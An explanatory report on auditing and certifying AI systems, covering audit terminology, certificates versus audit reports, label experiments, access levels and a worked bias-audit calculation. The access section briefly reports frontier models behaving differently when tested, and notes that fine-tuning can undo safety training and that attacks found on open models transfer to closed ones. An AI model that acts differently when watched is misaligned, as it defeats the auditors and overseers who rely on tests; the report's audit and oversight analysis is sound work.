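# Auditing and Certification of AI Systems: What Each Does in Ethics and Regulation, and Whether They Change Developers' Behaviour

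## What are an audit and a certificate, and why would AI need either?

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria, ending in reported findings. An AI certificate is an outside body's formal statement that a product, organisation or person meets a given standard. Neither practice began with AI. Accountants audit company books and laboratories test electrical goods for people who must rely on things they cannot check. Since the late 2010s, researchers, companies and governments have applied the same practices to AI, from software that screens job applicants to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Demand for independent assessment is still rising. In the United States, policymakers, industry leaders and advocates are all calling for it, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI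 Assessment in 2026* (2026).

### What outsiders cannot see

A hospital that buys a program for reading scans knows the price and has the sales material, but the maker also knows which patients the test data came from, how often the program failed and what the engineers left untested. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. It does harm mainly because the maker has a reason to overstate the product's safety. Safety claims help to sell products, and making a claim costs less than doing the work that would justify it.

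Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, say that buyers face two problems, which are picking a good supplier and then finding out whether that supplier keeps to the agreement. They also sort a product's hidden qualities by how hard they are to observe. "Credence attributes" show up only over many observations. For example, one rejected applicant cannot tell whether a hiring tool is biased, but someone who collects ten thousand of its decisions probably can. "Potemkin attributes" never show up from outside, however long one watches. They include how a developer built its system and whether it tested the model thoroughly before release. Outside testing can therefore settle some questions about an AI system, but to settle the rest, the developer has to give someone inside access.

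The gap also distorts competition. Careful developers pay for safety work, while less careful ones can make similar claims more cheaply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as adverse selection. A buyer who cannot tell the two apart has no reason to pay the careful developer more.

Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to disclose more than they do now, but they think disclosure alone is not enough. Some details are legitimately secret (a full account of a model's safeguards, for example, would help people trying to break them), and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Companies also rarely publish the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. An auditor bound by confidentiality can read the sensitive material and publish only the conclusions.

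Developers also have a limited understanding of their own systems, which Brundage and colleagues list, alongside commercial incentives, as a reason for outside review. An audit can find faults that nobody inside the company had looked for, as well as report what the company already knew.

The gap in information between developers and outsiders creates the need for an audit, but it can also obstruct one. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists lack of access to information about AI systems as one of four barriers facing the firms that examine them. Clients may cite commercial confidentiality, or fear that sharing too much will weaken their security.

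### Six terms and a kettle

An evaluation measures a product's properties. For example, a laboratory boils an electric kettle a few thousand times and measures how hot the handle gets and whether current leaks into the casing. The AI counterparts are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks, and red-team tests, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour.

An audit adds criteria and a finding. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far the criteria are met. The criteria may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own policies. At the kettle factory, an auditor might check the test records for a sample of batches, ask staff what they do with a unit that fails,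 and compare their answers with the written procedure. The evidence can include the laboratory's measurements, or a check on a single claim, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used to train a model.

Assurance is the justified confidence that people gain from such an examination, and it comes in degrees. An auditor who reads only the factory's own records provides less assurance than one who picks kettles at random and takes them apart. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these degrees for developers of the most capable models.

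Conformity assessment is the broadest term. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint vocabulary standard of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as any demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. It includes testing, inspection, certification and the maker's own checks. An assessment can also find that the requirements are not fulfilled.

Certification is narrower. *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum, uses the ISO/IEC definition of certification as "third-party attestation" about products, processes, systems or persons. To attest is to issue a statement, after a decision, that somebody has demonstrated that the requirements are met. The mark on the base of the kettle is such a statement. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data project, repeats the same standard's caveat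 that the statement conveys assurance but gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial. It applies to the organisations that examine products, so AI models, like other products, are not themselves accredited, though marketing copy is sometimes unclear about this.

### First, second and third parties

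ISO and IEC classify examiners by their interest in what they examine. The first party is the maker. The second party has a user's interest, such as a bank that tests a vendor's credit-scoring model. The third party is independent of both maker and user.

A consultant who runs a company's internal audits on its behalf and under its control still counts as first party, because control matters more than employment. By this rule, an AI developer that hires a contractor to test a model on the developer's terms has examined itself.

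ISO/IEC class regulators as second parties, reasoning that they represent consumers and the public, but ISO's auditing guidelines class government agencies and regulatory authorities as third parties.

### From standard to reliance

Between the requirement on paper and the shopper who trusts the kettle, the work passes through several hands:

1. A standards body, a government or an industry group writes the standard. ISO publishes many of the best-known ones and issues no certificates itself.
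2. An auditor or a laboratory gathers evidence and compares it with the standard.
3. A certifier reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. One organisation may do both the assessing and the certifying, or two may share the work.
4. An accreditor checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. In the United Kingdom this is UKAS, the national accreditation service. Internationally, the Global Accreditation Cooperation has taken over the role that IAF held until it closed at the start of 2026.
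5. A regulator, buyer or insurer relies on the result, usually without looking at any of the earlier steps.

All of these links are in place for kettles, but several are new or missing for AI. The UK government reported in September 2025 that technical standards for AI and for those who examine it were still developing, and that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. UKAS was then working on accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

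*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, draws on interviews with experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. In those fields too, certification was consistently among the last governance tools to mature, since a certifier needs an agreed standard to certify against.

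With AI, the difficulty starts before the standard is written, because people don't agree on its aims as readily as they agree that a kettle must not electrocute its owner. The Certification Working Group, an international panel of experts, points out in *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) that early management standards for AI either left "responsible" development undefined or defined it in detail that did not necessarily match what governments and society wanted. The group argues that governments have to settle the objectives first. That seems right, because a certifier can check whether a company meets a fairness requirement but has no special authority to decide what counts as fair.

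Many audits do not lead to a certificate and were never meant to. A company's internal audit goes to its managers, a journalist's investigation ends in an article, and a regulator's inspection may end in an order to change something. A third-party certificate, however, is normally based on an audit or a test, although Cihon and colleagues note that the assessment can be as light as a review of the application papers.

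### Trust and trustworthiness

CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) bases its case for outside checks on the difference between trust, which is an attitude people hold, and trustworthiness, which is a property of the thing they trust. People who trust a bad system risk harm, while those who distrust a good one lose its benefits. For trust to match trustworthiness, somebody has to find out whether the system deserves trust and then tell the people concerned in a form they can use. CDEI calls these the information problem and the communication problem.

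A certification badge on a website takes a second to read, and it reassures readers equally well whether the work behind it was thorough or careless. Cihon and colleagues describe two ways a badge can mislead. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the holder does not meet the criteria. In "means-ends decoupling", the holder meets the criteria, but the criteria do not serve their purpose, as would happen if a kettle safety standard tested the length of the cord and ignored the wiring. The second failure is harder to catch because the holder has followed the rules. Audits can be abused in the same way, and critics use the term "audit-washing" for a company's use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than it has been shown to be.

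Conversely, a system can become more trustworthy without the public knowing, as when a developer's internal auditors find a fault and the engineers repair it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, observe that outsiders seldom see the results of internal audits and do not regard such audits as independent.

### Where the practices came from

The word audit comes from the Latin for a hearing, and early auditors listened to spoken accounts. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act required directors to give investors audited statements. Shareholders no longer ran the companies they owned and needed a check on the managers who did. Accountants still describe an engagement in terms that suit AI well enough: a responsible party, a practitioner and a user, joined by an agreed subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The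 vocabulary of certification, according to ISO/IEC, grew from a handful of terms for certifying manufactured goods against standards. This origin causes some trouble for AI because a product such as a kettle stays the same after it leaves the factory, while a developer can alter an AI system every week. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days.

Social scientists gave "audit" a different meaning. Since the 1950s they have run field tests for discrimination, sending out people or applications that differ in one characteristic and comparing the responses. In a 2004 American study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and found that white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Christian Sandvig and colleagues took up the method for online platforms in a 2014 article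 on auditing algorithms. Two years later the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, and in 2018 the *Gender Shades* study tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender. AI auditing inherited both the accountant's method, an arranged inspection of internal records, and the field tester's, which gives no notice and observes only how the system responds.

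### What the words mean from here on

Given this double inheritance, writers on AI unsurprisingly use the terms inconsistently. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) called the work of defining terms in AI policy "ongoing and fluid". In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" only for a check on a system's outcomes, mostly done after deployment and somewhat punitive, and "assurance" for constructive work that also covers how people built the system. Brundage and colleagues include the developer's governance and security practices in an audit, so their "audit" is roughly what Kim and colleagues call "assurance". Kim and colleagues also call anyone outside the development team a third party, which, read literally, would include someone from another department at the same company. Cihon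 and colleagues accept the term "self-certification" for what ISO/IEC would call a declaration. A company's claim to have had a "third-party audit" may therefore be true under one definition but not another.

In this report, an audit is an examination with criteria, evidence and reported findings. It may look at processes or outcomes, before or after release, and any party may conduct it. A field test counts as an audit if it holds the system to a stated norm such as equal treatment, but a benchmark score alone is an evaluation. Assurance means the confidence that such checks produce, except in official names and titles. Certification means attestation by a third party independent of both maker and customer. The report calls a maker's own statement a declaration, and it does not call regulators certifiers. The auditee is the organisation being examined, which usually pays the auditor.

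## What does a certificate tell you that an audit report does not, and the reverse?

A certificate gives a verdict, while an audit report sets out what the auditor examined and found. A good report also indicates how far to believe the result. Both documents may be based on the same evidence.

| | Certificate | Audit report |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Does this meet the standard? | How does this compare with the criteria, and on what evidence? |
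| Object examined | The product, process, person or organisation named on the certificate | Whatever the agreed scope covers, from a single claim to a whole company |
| Criteria | A standard, the same for every applicant | A law, a contract, a standard or the company's own policy |
| Output | A pass, often shown as a badge | Scope, method, evidence, findings and often recommendations |
| Intended reader | Buyers and the public, who have little time or expertise | Managers, clients, regulators and specialists |
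| Period of validity | A stated term, for example three years with checks in between | The dates of the examination, unless the auditor states conditions for later use |
| Consequence of failure | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal | A list of faults; any penalty comes from a law, a contract or publicity |

Real documents don't always fit these types. Some auditors end their reports with an overall opinion that readers treat as a pass, and some certifiers publish a summary of their evidence.

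### One CV-screening tool, two documents

A hypothetical vendor sells software that scores CVs so that employers can interview the highest-scoring applicants. The vendor has a certificate for the software under a standard that covers data security, record-keeping and fairness. To meet the fairness requirement, the software needs an impact ratio of at least 0.80 for women. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so software that selects 20% of women and 25% of men has a ratio of 0.80.

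The vendor also has an audit report. The auditor ran the tool on 20,000 old applications to three retail chains and found an impact ratio of 0.82 for women. The auditor could not test for age or disability because the retailers had not recorded them. (The vendor, the standard and the figures are all invented.)

A job applicant who sees the certificate on a careers page learns that someone outside the vendor checked the hiring tool against a fairness requirement. From the audit report, she would also learn that the tool selected men somewhat more often and that the auditor did not look at age. If she is 58, that omission may matter more to her than the rest of the report. She cannot conclude from either document that the tool scored her own CV correctly.

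An employer can use the certificate to quickly cut a list of ten vendors to five, but not to rank those five. The report takes longer to read but is more useful for choosing among them. An engineering firm, for example, would notice that the test data came from shops, whose applicants may differ a lot from its own, and could ask the vendor to repeat the test on engineering applications before signing.

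A regulator learns from a certificate which standard the tool met and who vouched for it. If the law recognises that standard, the certificate may be enough to let the product onto the market. To investigate a complaint, the regulator needs the software version, sample and method from the audit report so that its staff can repeat the test. The report still does not settle whether an employer broke discrimination law, because that depends partly on how the employer used the scores.

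### The certificate as a signal

Cihon and colleagues argue that certification narrows the information gap between developers and outsiders by giving suppliers a new signal. In economics, a signal is an action that reveals hidden quality because a low-quality seller would not profit from imitating it.

Suppose a certificate brings a vendor $50,000 in extra profit and the certifier charges $10,000. A careful vendor already tests for bias and needs only another $10,000 of paperwork, so it gains $30,000 by applying. A careless vendor would also have to spend $70,000 on engineering, so it would lose $40,000. Only the careful vendor applies, so a buyer can infer that a certified vendor is careful. If the certifier stops checking closely, the careless vendor can skip the engineering and pay only for the fee and the paperwork. Both vendors then get certified, and a buyer can no longer use the certificate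 to tell them apart.

In *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) apply this theory to web seals, the trust badges that online businesses display, and put the usual price of a seal at $2,500 to $75,000 a year. The cost of meeting the criteria is what distinguishes careful firms from careless ones. A high fee does little by itself to distinguish them, since both can pay it just as easily.

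Cihon and colleagues draw advice from earlier research on certification. Assessors should collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and they should return regularly. Failing should seriously harm the applicant's reputation or sales. The assessment should also not be so burdensome that it deters good applicants, but this is hard to reconcile with collecting independent evidence, which takes time and money.

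### What a pass mark throws away

A certificate shows only that a tool passed. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.82 gets the same certificate as one with 0.99, while tools at 0.79 and 0.81 get opposite results even though the difference between them may be due to chance. In the invented audit above, suppose that half of the 20,000 applications came from women and that the tool selected a quarter of the men. The measured ratio of 0.82 then has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.04, so the true ratio could be below the pass mark. A competent auditor would include that margin in the report, but the certificate would not show it.

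A threshold also affects what vendors do. One that has reached 0.81 gains nothing from the certificate by improving to 0.95.

A graded label keeps more information than a pass-or-fail certificate. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners prototype labels for AI models, based on the EU's energy labels. The labels gave each model's accuracy and resource use. The practitioners found them easier to follow than research papers and technical fact sheets, though some still misunderstood parts. The researchers conclude that no single label suits everyone and recommend interactive labels that let readers choose how much detail to see.

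More detail does not reliably produce better decisions, though. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which people could hand each task to one of ten AI systems, some of them "lemons", or bad products that look like good ones. Some participants had no information about quality, some saw an accuracy score, and some saw both that and a score for the quality of the underlying data. The accuracy score alone helped people avoid lemons, enough to offset a doubling of their number, but the benefit shrank when lemons dominated the market. Participants with full information also avoided the lemons, but they handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. A busy employer may do reasonably well with a coarse indicator, provided that it measures something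 relevant and most products are decent.

### How likely is a certified system to be sound?

The buyer wants to know how likely a certified system is to be sound, meaning that it has the qualities the certificate stands for. That depends on how often the certifier makes mistakes and on who applied, and the certificate shows neither. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose that 70% of CV-screening tools are sound and that every vendor applies. The certifier passes 95% of sound tools and 30% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 tools, 700 are sound and 665 of those pass, while 300 are unsound and 90 of those pass. The certifier has issued 755 certificates, so the probability that a certified tool is sound is

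0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.665 / 0.755 ≈ 88%.

The certificate has raised the buyer's confidence from 70% to 88%, which is useful. But vendors choose whether to apply, and those with a weak product may be the most eager for a badge. If only 40% of applicants are sound, the same certifier, working to the same standard, produces

0.40 × 0.95 / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.38 / 0.56 ≈ 68%.

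A buyer who picked a tool at random from the whole market would do slightly better. With these error rates, certified tools fall below the market average once fewer than about 42% of applicants are sound. Researchers have measured this kind of adverse selection among certified websites. A stricter certifier can correct much of the problem. If it passed only 10% of unsound tools, the figure for the weak pool of applicants would rise from 68% to 86%.

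By the same arithmetic, what a buyer can infer from a missing certificate depends on how many vendors apply. If every vendor applies, a tool without a certificate has failed the assessment, and only about 14% of such tools are sound. Most uncertified tools were never assessed if few vendors apply, so the missing certificate is very weak evidence of whether they are sound.

An audit report makes readers less dependent on the missing rates, though it does not supply them. It gives evidence about this particular tool, and an expert can judge the strength of that evidence directly.

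### How people read AI labels

Few people who meet a certificate will do this arithmetic, and experiments on what a badge does to them disagree.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to rate how far they would trust AI in two scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after telling them that the AI had earned the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss certificate. Average trust rose by 9 points, from 49 to 58, for high-stakes uses such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and by nearly 7 points, from 67 to 73, for low-stakes uses such as music recommendations. Since the same people gave both ratings, they could probably guess what the researchers expected of the label, which may have inflated the effect.

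de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing the label to some participants and not to others. Their main example was a fictional tool, MyJob, that decides which applicants get an interview. Among 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, the label raised the stated intention to use such a tool by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, with 232 people, a plain badge raised it by 2.2 points and a badge that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI by 2.5. The third experiment had 846 participants, recruited to resemble the British population, and the gain was much smaller, at about 0.6 points. The stakes made no detectable difference.

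In the third experiment, people who saw a labelled system also rated the competence of an unlabelled one about 0.3 points lower than people who saw no label. Whether they were right depends on how many vendors apply, as in the arithmetic above. The researchers also told participants that the unlabelled system had not received a certificate, and real products are unlikely to carry such a notice.

Other experiments found no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally left trust in an AI system unchanged, although trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues told 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group had a human adviser. The others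 had a robo-advisor, a program that invests on a client's behalf, which came with no quality information, with a certificate from the German testing organisation TÜV, or with a mathematical proof that it respected the client's preferences. Trust in the three programs was almost identical, at 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5. People invested an average of about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

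The investment's result did affect trust in that experiment. Participants who later heard that the investment had made money trusted their adviser far more (by 1.25 standard deviations) than those who heard it had lost money, even though the researchers had named market conditions as one cause of the result.

These studies may disagree partly because they told participants different things about the certification. Tausch and colleagues said that the TÜV certificate for a program called FinBot "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". De Almeida and colleagues said that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, and gave no such warning. A certificate may persuade people less when they are told its limits, but nobody has yet tested this by varying the warning alone.

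Whether a label calls AI "trustworthy" or "reliable" seems to matter little. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then three stories about driver-assistance systems. The wording did not change how people judged the systems in the stories. On a questionnaire about accepting the technology, "trustworthy" raised only two of eight ratings, those for ease of use and benevolence. The study did not include a certificate, so its results apply to the wording of labels and not to the value of outside checks.

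Once people have used an AI system, their experience with it seems to matter more than its certificate. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 participants used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before use, they trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant towards it. After use, trust depended mainly on how well the system had performed. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified. Oddly, certification also helped people using the unreliable system to accept its advice when the advice was correct.

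Stated trust is a weak guide to behaviour, and most of the certificate experiments measured only what people said they would do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a warning rather than a certificate. Researchers told some of 2,610 participants that an AI system tended to flatter its users. The warning slightly lowered trust in the system's performance, by 0.11 standard deviations, and had limited effect on how far the system's advice swayed them.

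### The trust tipping point

One explanation for the mixed results is that a seal helps only when people have doubts. Adam, Niehage and colleagues (2020), in *Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point*, tested this on websites with 240 participants. Seals made a website seem more trustworthy if it had looked doubtful without them, but made no significant difference above a certain level of initial trustworthiness. Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, found the same pattern in an online experiment with 191 people. In their field experiment with 306 people, certificates did not make visitors to an already trusted site more likely to register.

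The idea fits some of the AI results, such as the Swiss survey, where the label helped most in the scenarios that people had trusted least. It is harder to square with the robo-advisor study. Participants there started near the middle of the trust scale, so their trust could have risen, but the certificate had no effect. The tipping point would have to be quite low to explain that. The idea also doesn't explain why trust in the issuer mattered so much to Wischnewski and colleagues' participants. Initial trust is probably one influence among several, along with the certifier's reputation and the wording around the badge.

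OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises an interview study of what 15 AI experts and 15 lay users want from a certifier. The lay users were more positive about certification, while the experts reserved judgement until they knew how rigorous the process was. Both groups preferred independent certifiers to private companies. Lay users favoured an annual check, while experts wanted a new check whenever the developer updates the system. The experts have the better case, since a developer can change a model the day after an annual check.

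### The expectation gap

Auditors use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think an examination guarantees and what the examiner covered. Tausch and colleagues cite an early online example, which Houston and Taylor documented in 1999. The WebTrust seal covered online shops' business and security practices, but consumers took it as a sign that the goods were of high quality.

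People can misread AI labels in the same way. The Digital Trust Label rests on 35 criteria in four categories: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about these words before running their survey. Eleven understood security as the label defines it, but only two understood fair user interaction that way. One of the reliability criteria concerns keeping the service running, but an employer could easily read "reliability" as a promise that a CV-screening tool picks good candidates. Some interviewees pointed out that the label did not cover accuracy, and worried that it might lead to "blind trust".

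Adding text to the label will not necessarily help. De Almeida and colleagues tested a longer label that listed seven principles but gave no results for any of them, yet people trusted it more than the plain one.

An audit report more often falls short in depth. Even a competent audit can leave open whether the company lied. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and only the highest lets auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They consider that level not yet feasible. In January 2026, they placed the best current practice at the first level, where auditors depend much more on what the company gives them.

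Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. They also propose a standard report structure that sets out the scope, level of assurance and reasoning alongside the conclusions. Boards and some regulators would receive the full text, while the public would receive a summary or a redacted version. This would protect secrets, but it would often give the least detail to the readers most likely to misjudge an audit's scope.

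Misplaced expectations can hurt honest companies as well as their customers. In an experiment with 757 people, Lins and colleagues found that consumers became sceptical when a seal seemed unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility. They then suspected the business displaying the seal of trying to manipulate them, and felt less protected. A vendor can lower this risk by printing the main limits next to the badge. For the CV-screening tool, one line would be enough: "Tested on retail applications; not tested for age or disability."

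## How is an AI system audited, step by step?

Auditors of an AI system first agree with the client on what to examine and which criteria to apply, and then on what access they will have. They read documents, interview staff, test the system and weigh the evidence. They show the auditee a draft so that it can correct factual errors, deliver their report, and later check whether the faults they found have been fixed. Brundage and colleagues propose much the same sequence for developers of the most capable models, based on how auditors usually work in other industries. In practice the steps overlap, because auditors who get a surprising test result go back to the staff with new questions.

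AI auditors have not agreed on how to carry out each step. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026. Researchers have not settled on one either. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, published in August 2026, Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and reviewed the 58 that covered auditing whole AI systems, not just the model. Fewer than 5% of these papers cited an established standard or certification, and about two-thirds proposed a new audit method instead of applying an existing one. The searches date from November 2024 and relied mainly on academic databases, so the 5% figure may understate how often commercial auditors now use established standards.

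### Scope and criteria

For the invented CV-screening tool, the vendor and the auditor might agree to test one version of the software on a year's applications for shop jobs, comparing results by sex and race. The criterion might be a minimum impact ratio for every group.

The auditor should write the criteria down before seeing any results, because there are many ways to analyse the data. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of bias audits of hiring tools, describes a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the best-looking figures. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, as many scientists do, but remain free to widen the scope later. A company that fixes a narrow scope at the start can formally keep its promises while the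 most serious risks go unexamined.

The scope also has to specify what is being audited. As Davis and colleagues summarise it, *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2025) divides the work into audits of governance, of the model and of the application. Suppose the CV-screening vendor built its tool on a general-purpose language model from a large developer. A governance audit would examine the developer's organisation, including how it obtains and documents its data and whom it allows to use the model. A model audit would examine the language model and how the training data shaped it. An application audit would examine the finished screening tool and its effects on applicants.

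A good result for one of these does not guarantee a good result for the others. A language model that tests well can still produce unfair shortlists if the vendor instructs it to mark down career breaks. Yet Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57% of the measures used for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system. They also found that many papers treated a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system.

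Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error and describe several forms it can take at a frontier developer. An auditor may examine the public chatbot and miss an internal research model that has wider permissions. Or the public product may be well protected against intruders while the servers that store the model are not, so a thief could run a stolen copy without its safeguards. They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware.

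### Access

The auditee controls most of what an auditor wants to see, so the two sides have to negotiate. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out what is at stake in that negotiation. They distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Faults that the chosen inputs trigger; different results for different groups | Faults that nobody thought to look for; causes |
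| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Faults that this information helps the auditor to search for | Most of the model's workings |
| White-box | The full model, with permission to modify it | Rare faults, dormant abilities, what information the model represents internally | How the developer built the model and what it knew |
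| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results, details of use | Where a fault came from; how the developer responded to its own findings | How the system behaves, unless the auditor can also query it |

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access, first because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which ones will cause trouble, so their tests can prove that a fault exists but not that there is none. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

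White-box access makes the search more efficient because auditors can calculate how each small change to an input would push the model towards or away from a failure, instead of trying changes blindly. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by using this method on open models and then trying the same attacks on the closed ones. Auditors with white-box access can also fine-tune a model (train it a little further) to see whether a dangerous ability comes back after safety training seemed to have removed it. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of examples undid the safety training almost entirely.

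Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. From outside, the auditor can only compare the model's answers across many conversations. With white-box access, the auditor can record the model's internal activity and train a simple program to predict from it whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program cannot do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally, and so can't adjust its answers to them. This is stronger evidence than a set of conversations without visible sycophancy, but it is not conclusive, because the program may have been too crude to detect the information. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are still imperfect.

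Outside-the-box access lets auditors examine qualities that customers cannot observe from the product itself. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that others had overlooked. An auditor can also learn from internal test results that a developer knew about a fault, and what it did next.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Auditors can easily repeat queries, the method works for any kind of model, and the results show what the system does in use. However, frontier models may behave differently when tested. According to Krywko, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce reported in August 2026 that such models adapt to who appears to be asking.

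The two positions are compatible, because the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor can use outputs and good data about applicants to find out whether a CV-screening tool selects men more often than women, but cannot establish from outputs alone that a model has no hidden ability to help with a weapon.

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that trade secrets or the model itself could leak. Casper and colleagues think this risk is manageable. An auditor can run analyses on the developer's servers and receive only the results, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work inside nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts already bind financial auditors who see sensitive records, and Mökander and colleagues add that IT auditors in other fields routinely get full access to internal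 reports. The harder problem is that developers have good reason to offer as little access as they can unless the law requires more. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can tell whether they inspected the system or only queried it from outside.

### Documents and interviews

Auditors use documents to learn what a company meant to do and interviews to help find out what it does. Kim and colleagues have developed materials for this stage, including a table of who is responsible for what during a system's life, questions for each role (among them managers, developers, users and people the system affects), a rubric for grading the system against good practice and a template for the report. They tried these materials on a large private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then asked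 six experts for their views. The method revealed problems specific to each system. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is early evidence, since they ran the trials of their own method.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. He also argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role without one.

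Interviews can also mislead, because the audited organisation may choose whom the auditors meet and staff may repeat the official account. Auditors can check what people say against the records, for instance by comparing the written policy on releasing new models with the decision logs from the last few releases.

### Testing: a bias audit with 200 applicants

The engineering firm that had doubts about test data from shops now asks for an audit on its own applicants. The tool assesses 100 men and 100 women, and it advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. (Gerchick and colleagues use the same figures to explain the calculation.) The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the impact ratio for women is

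0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

This is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". New York City's hiring law requires auditors to report impact ratios but sets no minimum.

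At first sight the tool has just passed. If it had advanced one woman fewer, though, the ratio would have been 0.78, and with one more it would have been 0.82. The standard error measures how much a result like this typically varies by chance from one sample to the next. For the gap between the two selection rates, it is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = √0.0049 = 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The measured gap is 10 points. Allowing the customary two standard errors either way, the true gap could be anything from about 4 points in favour of women to 24 points in favour of men. The corresponding range for the impact ratio is roughly 0.59 to 1.09.

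The auditor therefore cannot tell from this sample whether the tool favours men, since a true gap of 20 points would fit the data as well as no gap. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, the standard error would fall to about 2 points, and the auditor could be confident that a gap exists. But the impact ratio could still lie anywhere between about 0.73 and 0.88, so the auditor could not say whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

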